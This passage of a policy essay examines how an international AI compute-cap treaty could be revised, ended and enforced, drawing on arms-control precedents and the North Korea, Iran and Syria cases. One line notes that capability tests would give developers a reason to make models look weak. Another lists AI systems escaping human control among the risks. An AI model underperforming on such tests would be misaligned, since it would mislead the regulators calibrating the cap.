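A **preparatory commission** builds the organisation before the treaty enters into force. The one for the chemical weapons inspectorate started work in February 1993, a month after governments began signing the convention. It spent four years hiring and training inspectors and writing their procedures, and the first inspections took place within weeks of the convention's entry into force. Like the test ban's commission, an AI commission could begin without a treaty in force. It could test equipment, train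 staff and agree on the list of covered chips while parliaments debated the treaty. Two powers that did not want an agency could give the same tasks to a joint working group.

Early application would also discourage a last-minute rush. In the weeks before a testing moratorium in autumn 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out dozens of nuclear tests. AI developers who expected a cap would have the same reason to hurry, and the models they finished would still exist after the cap took effect. So a freeze on new training runs above the cap, starting on the day of signature, is probably the most useful provision to apply early.

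### Why a fixed cap loosens

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap allows what a larger amount of compute would have allowed at the start:

**Equivalent compute at the start = cap × g^t**

At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, 10^25 FLOP buys after two years what 9 × 10^25 bought when states signed.

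The estimate may be too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about 6. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

1. They took families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. The differences within a family show how much capability extra compute buys. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one.
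2. They used this to subtract the effect of compute from the scores of the best models. The remainder, which they attribute to better algorithms, rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. They converted that gain back into compute: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The first step is the weak point because only three model families had enough data. All three are versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Two families give a yearly factor of 4 or 5, and the third gives 20. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

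| Yearly efficiency gain | After two years, 10^25 FLOP buys what this bought at the start | Cap that would hold capability steady after two years | Time for the cap to loosen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 | Never |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^21 | 7 months |

Other estimates do not narrow the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3 to 60. There may be no single correct factor, because progress seems to depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that efficiency at very small scales may have risen only 20-fold over a decade in which others estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the gain it measured came from a single change, the move to the transformer design behind today's language models.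 A cap could therefore hold for some time and then loosen suddenly.

The published proposals disagree about where the cap should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that four propose an absolute limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At a threefold yearly gain, a fixed cap at the bottom of that range would, in a little over six years, permit what the top of the range permits now. At a sixfold gain, this would take less than four years.

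Lowering the cap solves only part of the problem. *The Closing Window* points out that as training becomes more efficient, dangerous runs can fit on clusters too small to monitor. If efficiency tripled every year, a run that needs 3,200 chips for 90 days today would need only 320 after 25 months. Inspectors would have to cover many more sites each time the cap fell, until monitoring compute stopped being practical. MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to prevent this, and if it worked, the cap would need far less revision.

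The definition of training compute also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how developers can build a capable model with little compute by distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one. If the rule ignores the compute used to train the large model, the small one may fall below the cap. The same paper quotes Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a criticism that applies most strongly to a threshold nobody can change.

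### Rules for changing a treaty

The slowest method is an **ordinary amendment**, which governments negotiate and then ratify like a new treaty. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. It took effect in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. China joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022. Scher and colleagues note that nobody has amended the NPT. An AI cap that needed ratification for each change would always be years behind AI development.

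The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called an **adjustment**, for chemicals it already controls:

1. Panels of experts review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. A party proposes a new limit at least six months before a meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
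4. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, with no ratification. A party that dislikes it can only leave the protocol.

The original Montreal Protocol would have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end their use completely in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that deadline forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, so states know in advance what a majority can decide.

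Shipping treaties use **tacit acceptance**, under which silence counts as consent. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of its parties to accept each amendment, and the amendments governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect. Under the 1974 convention, a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, can adopt a technical change by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this method to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules were in force by July 2004.

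Tacit acceptance suits an AI cap less well, because a state that objects in time is not bound by the change. In shipping this does limited harm, since other countries can turn away a ship that falls below the standard. A cap on training would achieve little if the United States or China opted out. Replacing tonnage with computing power would not help either, because the United States, with 75 per cent of that power by the estimate cited earlier, could block every change alone.

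Some treaties put details in technical annexes that members can change more easily than the main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the head of the inspectorate evaluates a proposed change, and the Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it is approved and takes effect 180 days later. The parties first changed the Convention's list of chemicals after a former Russian spy was poisoned in England in 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on it. Western governments proposed the addition that October, and it came into force in June 2020.

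New START let its joint commission change the treaty's technical protocol, provided the change did not affect either side's substantive rights and duties. Two governments that agree can make such a change in a single meeting. But a new training cap would be a substantive change, so an AI treaty's commission would need more authority than New START's had to make it.

| Method | Fastest likely time | States bound | Standing expert body |
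|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Two years or more | Those that ratify | Not needed |
| Adjustment | About a year | All parties | Needed for regular assessments |
| Tacit acceptance | About 18 months | All except objectors | Needed to prepare the changes |
| Technical annex (Chemical Weapons Convention) | About a year | All parties | Needed to evaluate proposals |
| Joint commission | Weeks, if both sides agree | Both parties | Not needed; each side uses its own experts |
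| Emergency order (MIRI agreement) | Immediate, for 30 days | All parties | Needed to issue the order |

Even a year is a long time if the cap loosens sixfold in that period. The MIRI agreement therefore keeps the thirty-day emergency power from the draft on If Anyone Builds It, but a change can last longer than thirty days only if the United States and China both approve it.

Scher and colleagues regard this need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. It makes the numerical limit hard to raise, but if algorithms improve despite the research ban, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. A government that wanted looser limits could then get them by refusing every reduction, without having to win a vote.

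States could reverse this by writing an automatic reduction into the treaty. The cap might fall to a third of its level each year unless the council voted to keep it higher. A deadlock would then keep the limits roughly as strict as states had intended, instead of weakening them. An expert body would still have to correct the schedule, because the rate of progress is so uncertain.

The MIRI agreement provides for the tests such a body would need. Its technical staff may examine legally trained models to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Al Ramiah and colleagues would likewise use capability tests to calibrate a compute threshold. If models trained with 10^24 FLOP began to match what 10^25 FLOP had achieved at the time of signature, the staff would propose a tenfold reduction in the threshold. But this would give developers a reason to make their models look weak.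 The tests also wouldn't reveal better methods that a government kept secret.

Two powers could have their own experts run the same tests, but each would suspect the other of choosing tests that favoured its companies. The need to revise limits is therefore one of the better reasons for having permanent international staff, even under a treaty whose parties inspect each other. The staff can be small, since the Montreal Protocol operates with a small secretariat and panels of outside experts.

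### What a legislature might delegate

Many legislators would object to letting an international council lower the cap. A tenfold reduction could make a company's next product illegal and force data centres worth billions of dollars into less profitable work. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and senators who approved a cap of 10^26 FLOP might have rejected one of 10^25.

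In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol about exemptions for a pesticide was not binding law in the United States. One reason was that treating it as law would raise doubts about whether Congress can give lawmaking power to an international body.

Congress had nevertheless found a way to keep up with changes to the Montreal Protocol. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, it told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out of a chemical whenever the protocol's schedule became faster. The international body set the schedule, but an American agency issued the binding rule under a law that Congress could repeal.

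The European Union has done something similar for AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in the European Parliament. The Parliament or the member governments can still block a change within three months, extendable to six, and either can withdraw the Commission's power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends thresholds that regulators can readily update. But a legislature may be much less willing to delegate the power to set a threshold that limits which models may exist.

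A treaty could make the council's power to move the cap easier to accept by limiting it. The council might be allowed to move the cap only by a published method and within a range that legislatures had approved. Any move outside that range would need ratification. The range would have to be wide. If the council could lower the cap by no more than a factor of ten, it would reach the bottom of the range in 25 months at a threefold yearly gain. A range that allowed a factor of one hundred would last about four years at that rate, or two and a half years at a sixfold gain.

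These limits on the council do not fully answer the objection. The power to lower a cap a hundredfold is large, however carefully the treaty describes it, and legislators could reasonably refuse to grant it. But they should compare it with the alternative, a fixed cap that in effect becomes looser every year. A legislature that insists on voting on every change has in practice accepted that loosening. It could instead approve a falling schedule once and vote only on exceptions.

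### How the limits would end

A cap may also need to rise if people learn to build more powerful systems safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight treaties or treaty groups: the 1991 START treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention with its Montreal Protocol. None includes criteria for ending the treaty entirely once its purpose is achieved. They mainly set out how a state can leave early.

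Finke compares several conditions for raising an AI cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI may still be unsafe by then, and developers could spend the last years before it preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be only weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope would be the most accurate condition, but one of the hardest to define.

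In one experiment that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty's members had accepted the first result as proof of safety, they would have raised the cap too early.

Nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the cap, so Finke would have states agree on how to write them later. The cap would apply from the start, for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption, and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

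The weakness of this plan is that the cap lapses without an extension, so a government that wanted to end it could reject every proposed condition and refuse to extend it. MIRI's agreement instead lasts indefinitely, and either power can refuse to relax it. The NPT offers a compromise. After its first 25 years, a majority of the parties had to extend it, either for a fixed period or forever, and in 1995 they chose forever. An AI treaty could use the same rule after five years, although a majority could not stop a great power from withdrawing. The treaty would also have to revise the cap during those five years, because threefold gains each year would loosen it 243-fold.

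Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had longer notice periods.

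The same short notice would help a party leaving for its own advantage. That party could spend the four months planning a large training run and start it the day its withdrawal took effect, while its rivals would have the same four months to prepare. MIRI's proposal to require a year's notice and the surrender of clusters would protect the other parties better but make both powers more reluctant to join. Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

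A notice period also works only if the departing state respects it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many governments still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, but inspectors had already left the country when North Korea made the 2003 announcement.

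## What happens after a violation is found

North Korea left the NPT ten years after IAEA inspectors found signs that it was hiding plutonium. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often cite cases like this. Wasil points out that the IAEA and the OPCW can investigate a violation but rely on governments, above all the great powers, to punish it. Brundage supports an AI agency but warns that it could not settle what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules. The cases of North Korea, Iran and Syria show how far these criticisms are right.

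### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Soon after inspections began, the IAEA found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) sets out what followed:

- **February 1993:** The agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.
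- **April 1993:** The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.
- **May 1993:** The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China abstained.
- **May 1994:** North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that stopped inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made.
- **October 1994:** The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil.

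IAEA inspectors stayed at the site for eight years to monitor the freeze, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it had been building. In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped. On 12 December North Korea announced the end of the freeze. By 27 December it had cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

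The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but for three and a half years the Council's members could not agree on a response. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme five days later.

Detection was quick and led to a deal that held back plutonium production for eight years. But the United States, rather than the Council, negotiated the deal, and the inspectors never got the full access they had demanded.

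### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions, and Russia and China voted for all of them.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. According to Brundage, the limits gave Iran a breakout time of about a year. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the limits. The United States nevertheless withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. The inspections worked, but the deal failed because the United States, which was not under inspection, left it.

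A separate dispute concerned uranium particles that inspectors had found at three undeclared sites. In June 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had given no technically credible explanation for them, as UN News (2025) reported. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel, which had been preparing an attack for months, began bombing the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

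Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it had verified all but eight kilograms of it. With further enrichment, that was enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also led the agency to withdraw its inspectors for their safety and Iran to suspend cooperation. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi told the Board that he could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Satellite images had shown regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

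Little had changed two reports later, when the IAEA issued its report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. Inspectors could visit the Bushehr power plant, but Iran gave them no access to its other declared sites and no information about them. A new round of American and Israeli attacks had begun in February. In June the American and Iranian presidents agreed that Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final deal, but three weeks later Trump declared that understanding over. Grossi now proposes "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran answers that American threats of further attacks make normal inspections impossible.

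The IAEA Board took 15 months to report its June 2025 finding to the Security Council. It had repeatedly waited to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. When the Board voted in September 2026, Russia and China opposed the referral. The Council is unlikely to act because both countries can veto any new sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

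By then the old UN sanctions had returned, because the Council's 2015 resolution included a "snapback" clause. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025. Russia and China say the return is invalid, and they can weaken the sanctions by continuing to trade with Iran.

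### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American attack, and the Security Council unanimously backed the destruction of its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW confirmed that all of them had been destroyed, along with 27 production facilities. No other case in this comparison shows a threat of force, a united Council and an inspectorate achieving so much so quickly.

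But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in March and April 2017. A joint UN–OPCW team was assigned to identify those responsible. After it blamed Syria for the April attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers, and no single state could veto that decision.

In April 2020 those staff blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote, the first time they had punished a member this way, according to Newsday (2026). The suspension did not make President Assad's government disclose anything.

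Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), over 100 sites may have been involved in the weapons programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. The new authorities have handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. The OPCW still had 19 open questions from its years of checking the old declaration, so its staff knew what to look for. Syria got its vote back in July 2026. As a permanent agency, the OPCW could not force Assad to tell the truth, but it kept the case open until he was overthrown.

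### The veto when the suspect is a great power

A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains. Council action against North Korea, Iran and Syria depended on Russia or China being willing to allow it. Under an AI agreement, the most important suspects would be the United States and China, and each could veto any measure against itself.

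Reporting an American or Chinese violation to the Security Council would therefore achieve little beyond publicity, whether the report came from an agency or a treaty council. States would have to agree in the treaty itself on the consequences of a violation by either country.

### Breakout time for AI

The IAEA's estimates of how long a state needs to turn nuclear material into weapon parts range from about a week to a year. For AI, Brundage thinks it plausible that some "very specific but important change" could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he adds that the most dangerous activities may take months.

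A thief could copy the 140-gigabyte model described earlier over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes (140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds). Nobody could intervene that quickly, so states would have to guard against such a theft in advance.

Training takes longer, but how much longer depends on the cap and on the chips a violator already has. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of how many chips a forbidden run needs.

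| Chips used | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 32,000 | 22 hours | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A government that used a permitted data centre of 100,000 chips for forbidden training could exceed MIRI's compute cap within a working day. That would violate the treaty, but it would not yet produce a dangerous system, since many existing models used more compute. Nobody has measured the real breakout time, which includes further training and testing and lasts until the developer has the capability the cap was meant to prevent.

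A response can prevent a breakout only if:

**time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time**

In the nuclear and chemical cases, the first penalty took longer to arrive than any of the training times in that table.

| Case | First evidence | Formal finding | First UN sanctions or loss of OPCW vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
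| Iran | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 |
| Syria | March 2017 | April 2020 | April 2021 |

Even Syria's punishment came four years after the attacks. Some of the delay was deliberate, because governments hoped the suspect would cooperate. They had time to negotiate for a few months when the breakout time was a year, as under the Iran deal. If it were 29 days, they would have to decide on the response before anyone broke the rules.

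### What governments could do

Scher and Thiergart's study of verification does not cover enforcement, and neither does much of the technical literature. Governments have several options for responding to a violation. The times below are rough estimates.

| Response | Who decides | Likely time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order a company to stop | Its own government | Hours |
| Resume one's own development | The other party | Immediate, but catching up takes months |
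| Stop chip sales | Exporting countries | Months to years |
| Impose trade sanctions | The Security Council, or governments separately | Years |
| Let a chip's permission expire | Whoever must renew it | Hours to weeks |
| Sabotage or bomb a data centre | One government | Hours to weeks, if prepared |

A company may break the rules without its government's knowledge. Belfield proposes that national regulators stop the training run and keep the company from building up large numbers of advanced chips. An international agency would help by telling the government what had happened and confirming to other countries that the run had stopped.

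If a government itself cheats, the simplest response is for the other party to stop complying too. This is the usual remedy in a treaty between two rivals, and the fear of it may be enough to deter cheating. But the violator has a head start, and both countries are then racing, which defeats the purpose of a cap meant for safety. The choice of institution matters because a government that wants to leave the agreement may invent a violation as an excuse. International inspectors could contradict the claim, whereas in a joint commission only the accused government could dispute it.

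**Stopping chip sales** works best against countries that import all their chips. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, an agency's finding would decide who could buy, so exporters would not have to argue over each case. But the violator would keep the chips it already has, which is a bigger problem if the cap is low, because a few hundred chips could exceed it within months. The United States already denies China its best chips, so it would have to start selling them before it could threaten to cut off sales.

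**Trade sanctions** helped to bring about the Iran deal, eight and a half years after the UN first imposed them. American or Chinese violations would be harder to punish, because most countries trade heavily with both. An AI treaty could copy the Iran deal's snapback clause, so that agreed penalties start automatically unless the treaty's council votes to stop them. To protect the falsely accused as well as punish violators, the council would have to decide by majority. If stopping the penalties required consensus, as in the MIRI agreement, a country that made a false accusation could keep them in force alone.

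### Chips that need permission from several parties

A more ambitious idea is to build the response into the chips. Each chip would run only while it held a valid permission, a short coded message signed by several parties. If the parties stopped signing, the chip would stop when its permission ran out, without anyone having to force a resisting government to comply.

The length of each permission limits how much computation a cheater could do. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week. Weekly renewal would therefore be enough for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, provided the parties noticed the violation in time. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to renew permission about every seven hours.

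The choice of who signs is harder. If the United States and China both had to sign for every chip, either could switch off the other's hospitals and banks during an unrelated quarrel. Neither would accept that. A rule requiring any two of three signatures, from the United States, China and an international agency, would avoid it:

- If the United States falsely accused China, China and the agency could keep the Chinese chips running.
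- If the agency confirmed the violation, it and the United States could both refuse to sign, and the chips would stop.
- The agency could not stop anyone's chips alone, because the two governments could outvote it.

An agency would make more difference to this response than to any other, because two governments cannot break a tie between themselves. It would also hold enormous power over every country except those two. Brazil, for example, would need outsiders' signatures to keep its own computers working, so other members would want safeguards such as a guaranteed supply for medical and public services.

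The technical obstacles are serious too. Chips already in use have no such lock, though the processor Scher and Thiergart describe could perhaps add one. They also warn that a state might extract a chip's secret key and fake its location. A state that could do that might also be able to remove the lock. The method would then work against companies and smaller countries but fail against the two powers it was mainly designed for. Armed forces are unlikely to put essential computers under a lock that an enemy helps control.

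### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang argue that states may restrain one another without a treaty. If one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and no country would try because it would know this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

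The threatened government would begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on training runs. If these failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance and keep data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

Sabotage can be quick because one government can decide on it alone, without facing a veto. But a saboteur has to act in advance, on intelligence about a project whose progress is hard to judge, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. Critics also object that states would respond by hiding, hardening or scattering their data centres, and that an attack on a nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war.

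The nuclear record partly supports these objections. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret weapons work. Israel and the United States bombed Iran when it had no nuclear weapons, but nobody has bombed North Korea since its first nuclear test. Sabotage can still delay a weapons program, and in AI a delay of a few months might matter. But bombing a building does not destroy copies of a model kept elsewhere.

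International inspections could make such attacks less likely by showing that a suspected project did not exist. They could also make attacks easier, because a register of every large data centre could be used as a list of targets. A government that expected its declarations to be used to plan a bombing campaign would have a strong reason to leave sites out. Verification and the threat of sabotage may therefore undermine each other, unless the parties promise not to attack declared sites while inspections continue.

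### States outside the agreement

A country that never joined the treaty would not violate it by training a forbidden system, and inspectors would have no right to enter. India, Pakistan and Israel all built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT.

Most outsiders could not train a frontier model without imported chips. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls that keep computing power in a few countries also reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. If the United States and China both kept to the cap and refused to supply an outsider, that country would have few ways to obtain a large cluster quickly. But such a refusal can weaken over time. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, suppliers formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the group exempted India, which still had not joined the NPT, largely because the United States wanted closer relations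 with it. Washington or Beijing might make a similar exception for a friendly country that wanted AI chips.

The Security Council could be more useful against a state outside the agreement than against a great power. It can bind every UN member, including those that haven't signed the agreement, and in 2004 it ordered all of them to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. If the five permanent members agreed, the Council could order similar controls on large AI clusters. But any one of them could veto the order to protect an outsider.

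An agency could watch outsiders through satellite images and trade records, and could offer them useful AI systems if they joined. A two-power council could threaten outsiders more effectively, since it would control most of the chips. Neither could do much about an outsider that stole a finished model, because that outsider would not need to train its own.

### Testing the response in advance

Much of this dispute depends on the length of the breakout time, which developers could help measure. With outside evaluators present, they could record how long a model takes to reach each dangerous ability from the start of training, including any further training after the initial run. They would have to repeat the measurement as methods improved.

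Governments could also run an exercise to compare ways of responding to a violation. American, Chinese and other officials would receive evidence of a fictional violation, some of it false within the scenario, and decide how to respond. One group would work through an agency with majority voting, another through a two-power council, and a third under rules that impose penalties automatically. The organisers would record how long each group took and how often it punished an innocent state.

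Whether shared control could work even against a great power depends on how long engineers with a state's resources and physical possession of the chips would need to remove the chip locks. It could work if they needed years, but not if they needed only weeks.

If a dangerous capability takes six months to develop after a violation begins, and officials can detect the violation and agree on a response within one month, penalties have time to work. The IAEA's slow record then mainly shows what to decide beforehand. If the capability takes only weeks, inspections can give a warning, but only limits already built into the chips or placed on the size of data centres could stop the violator. The US and China would then have to decide whether to accept such limits on their own machines.
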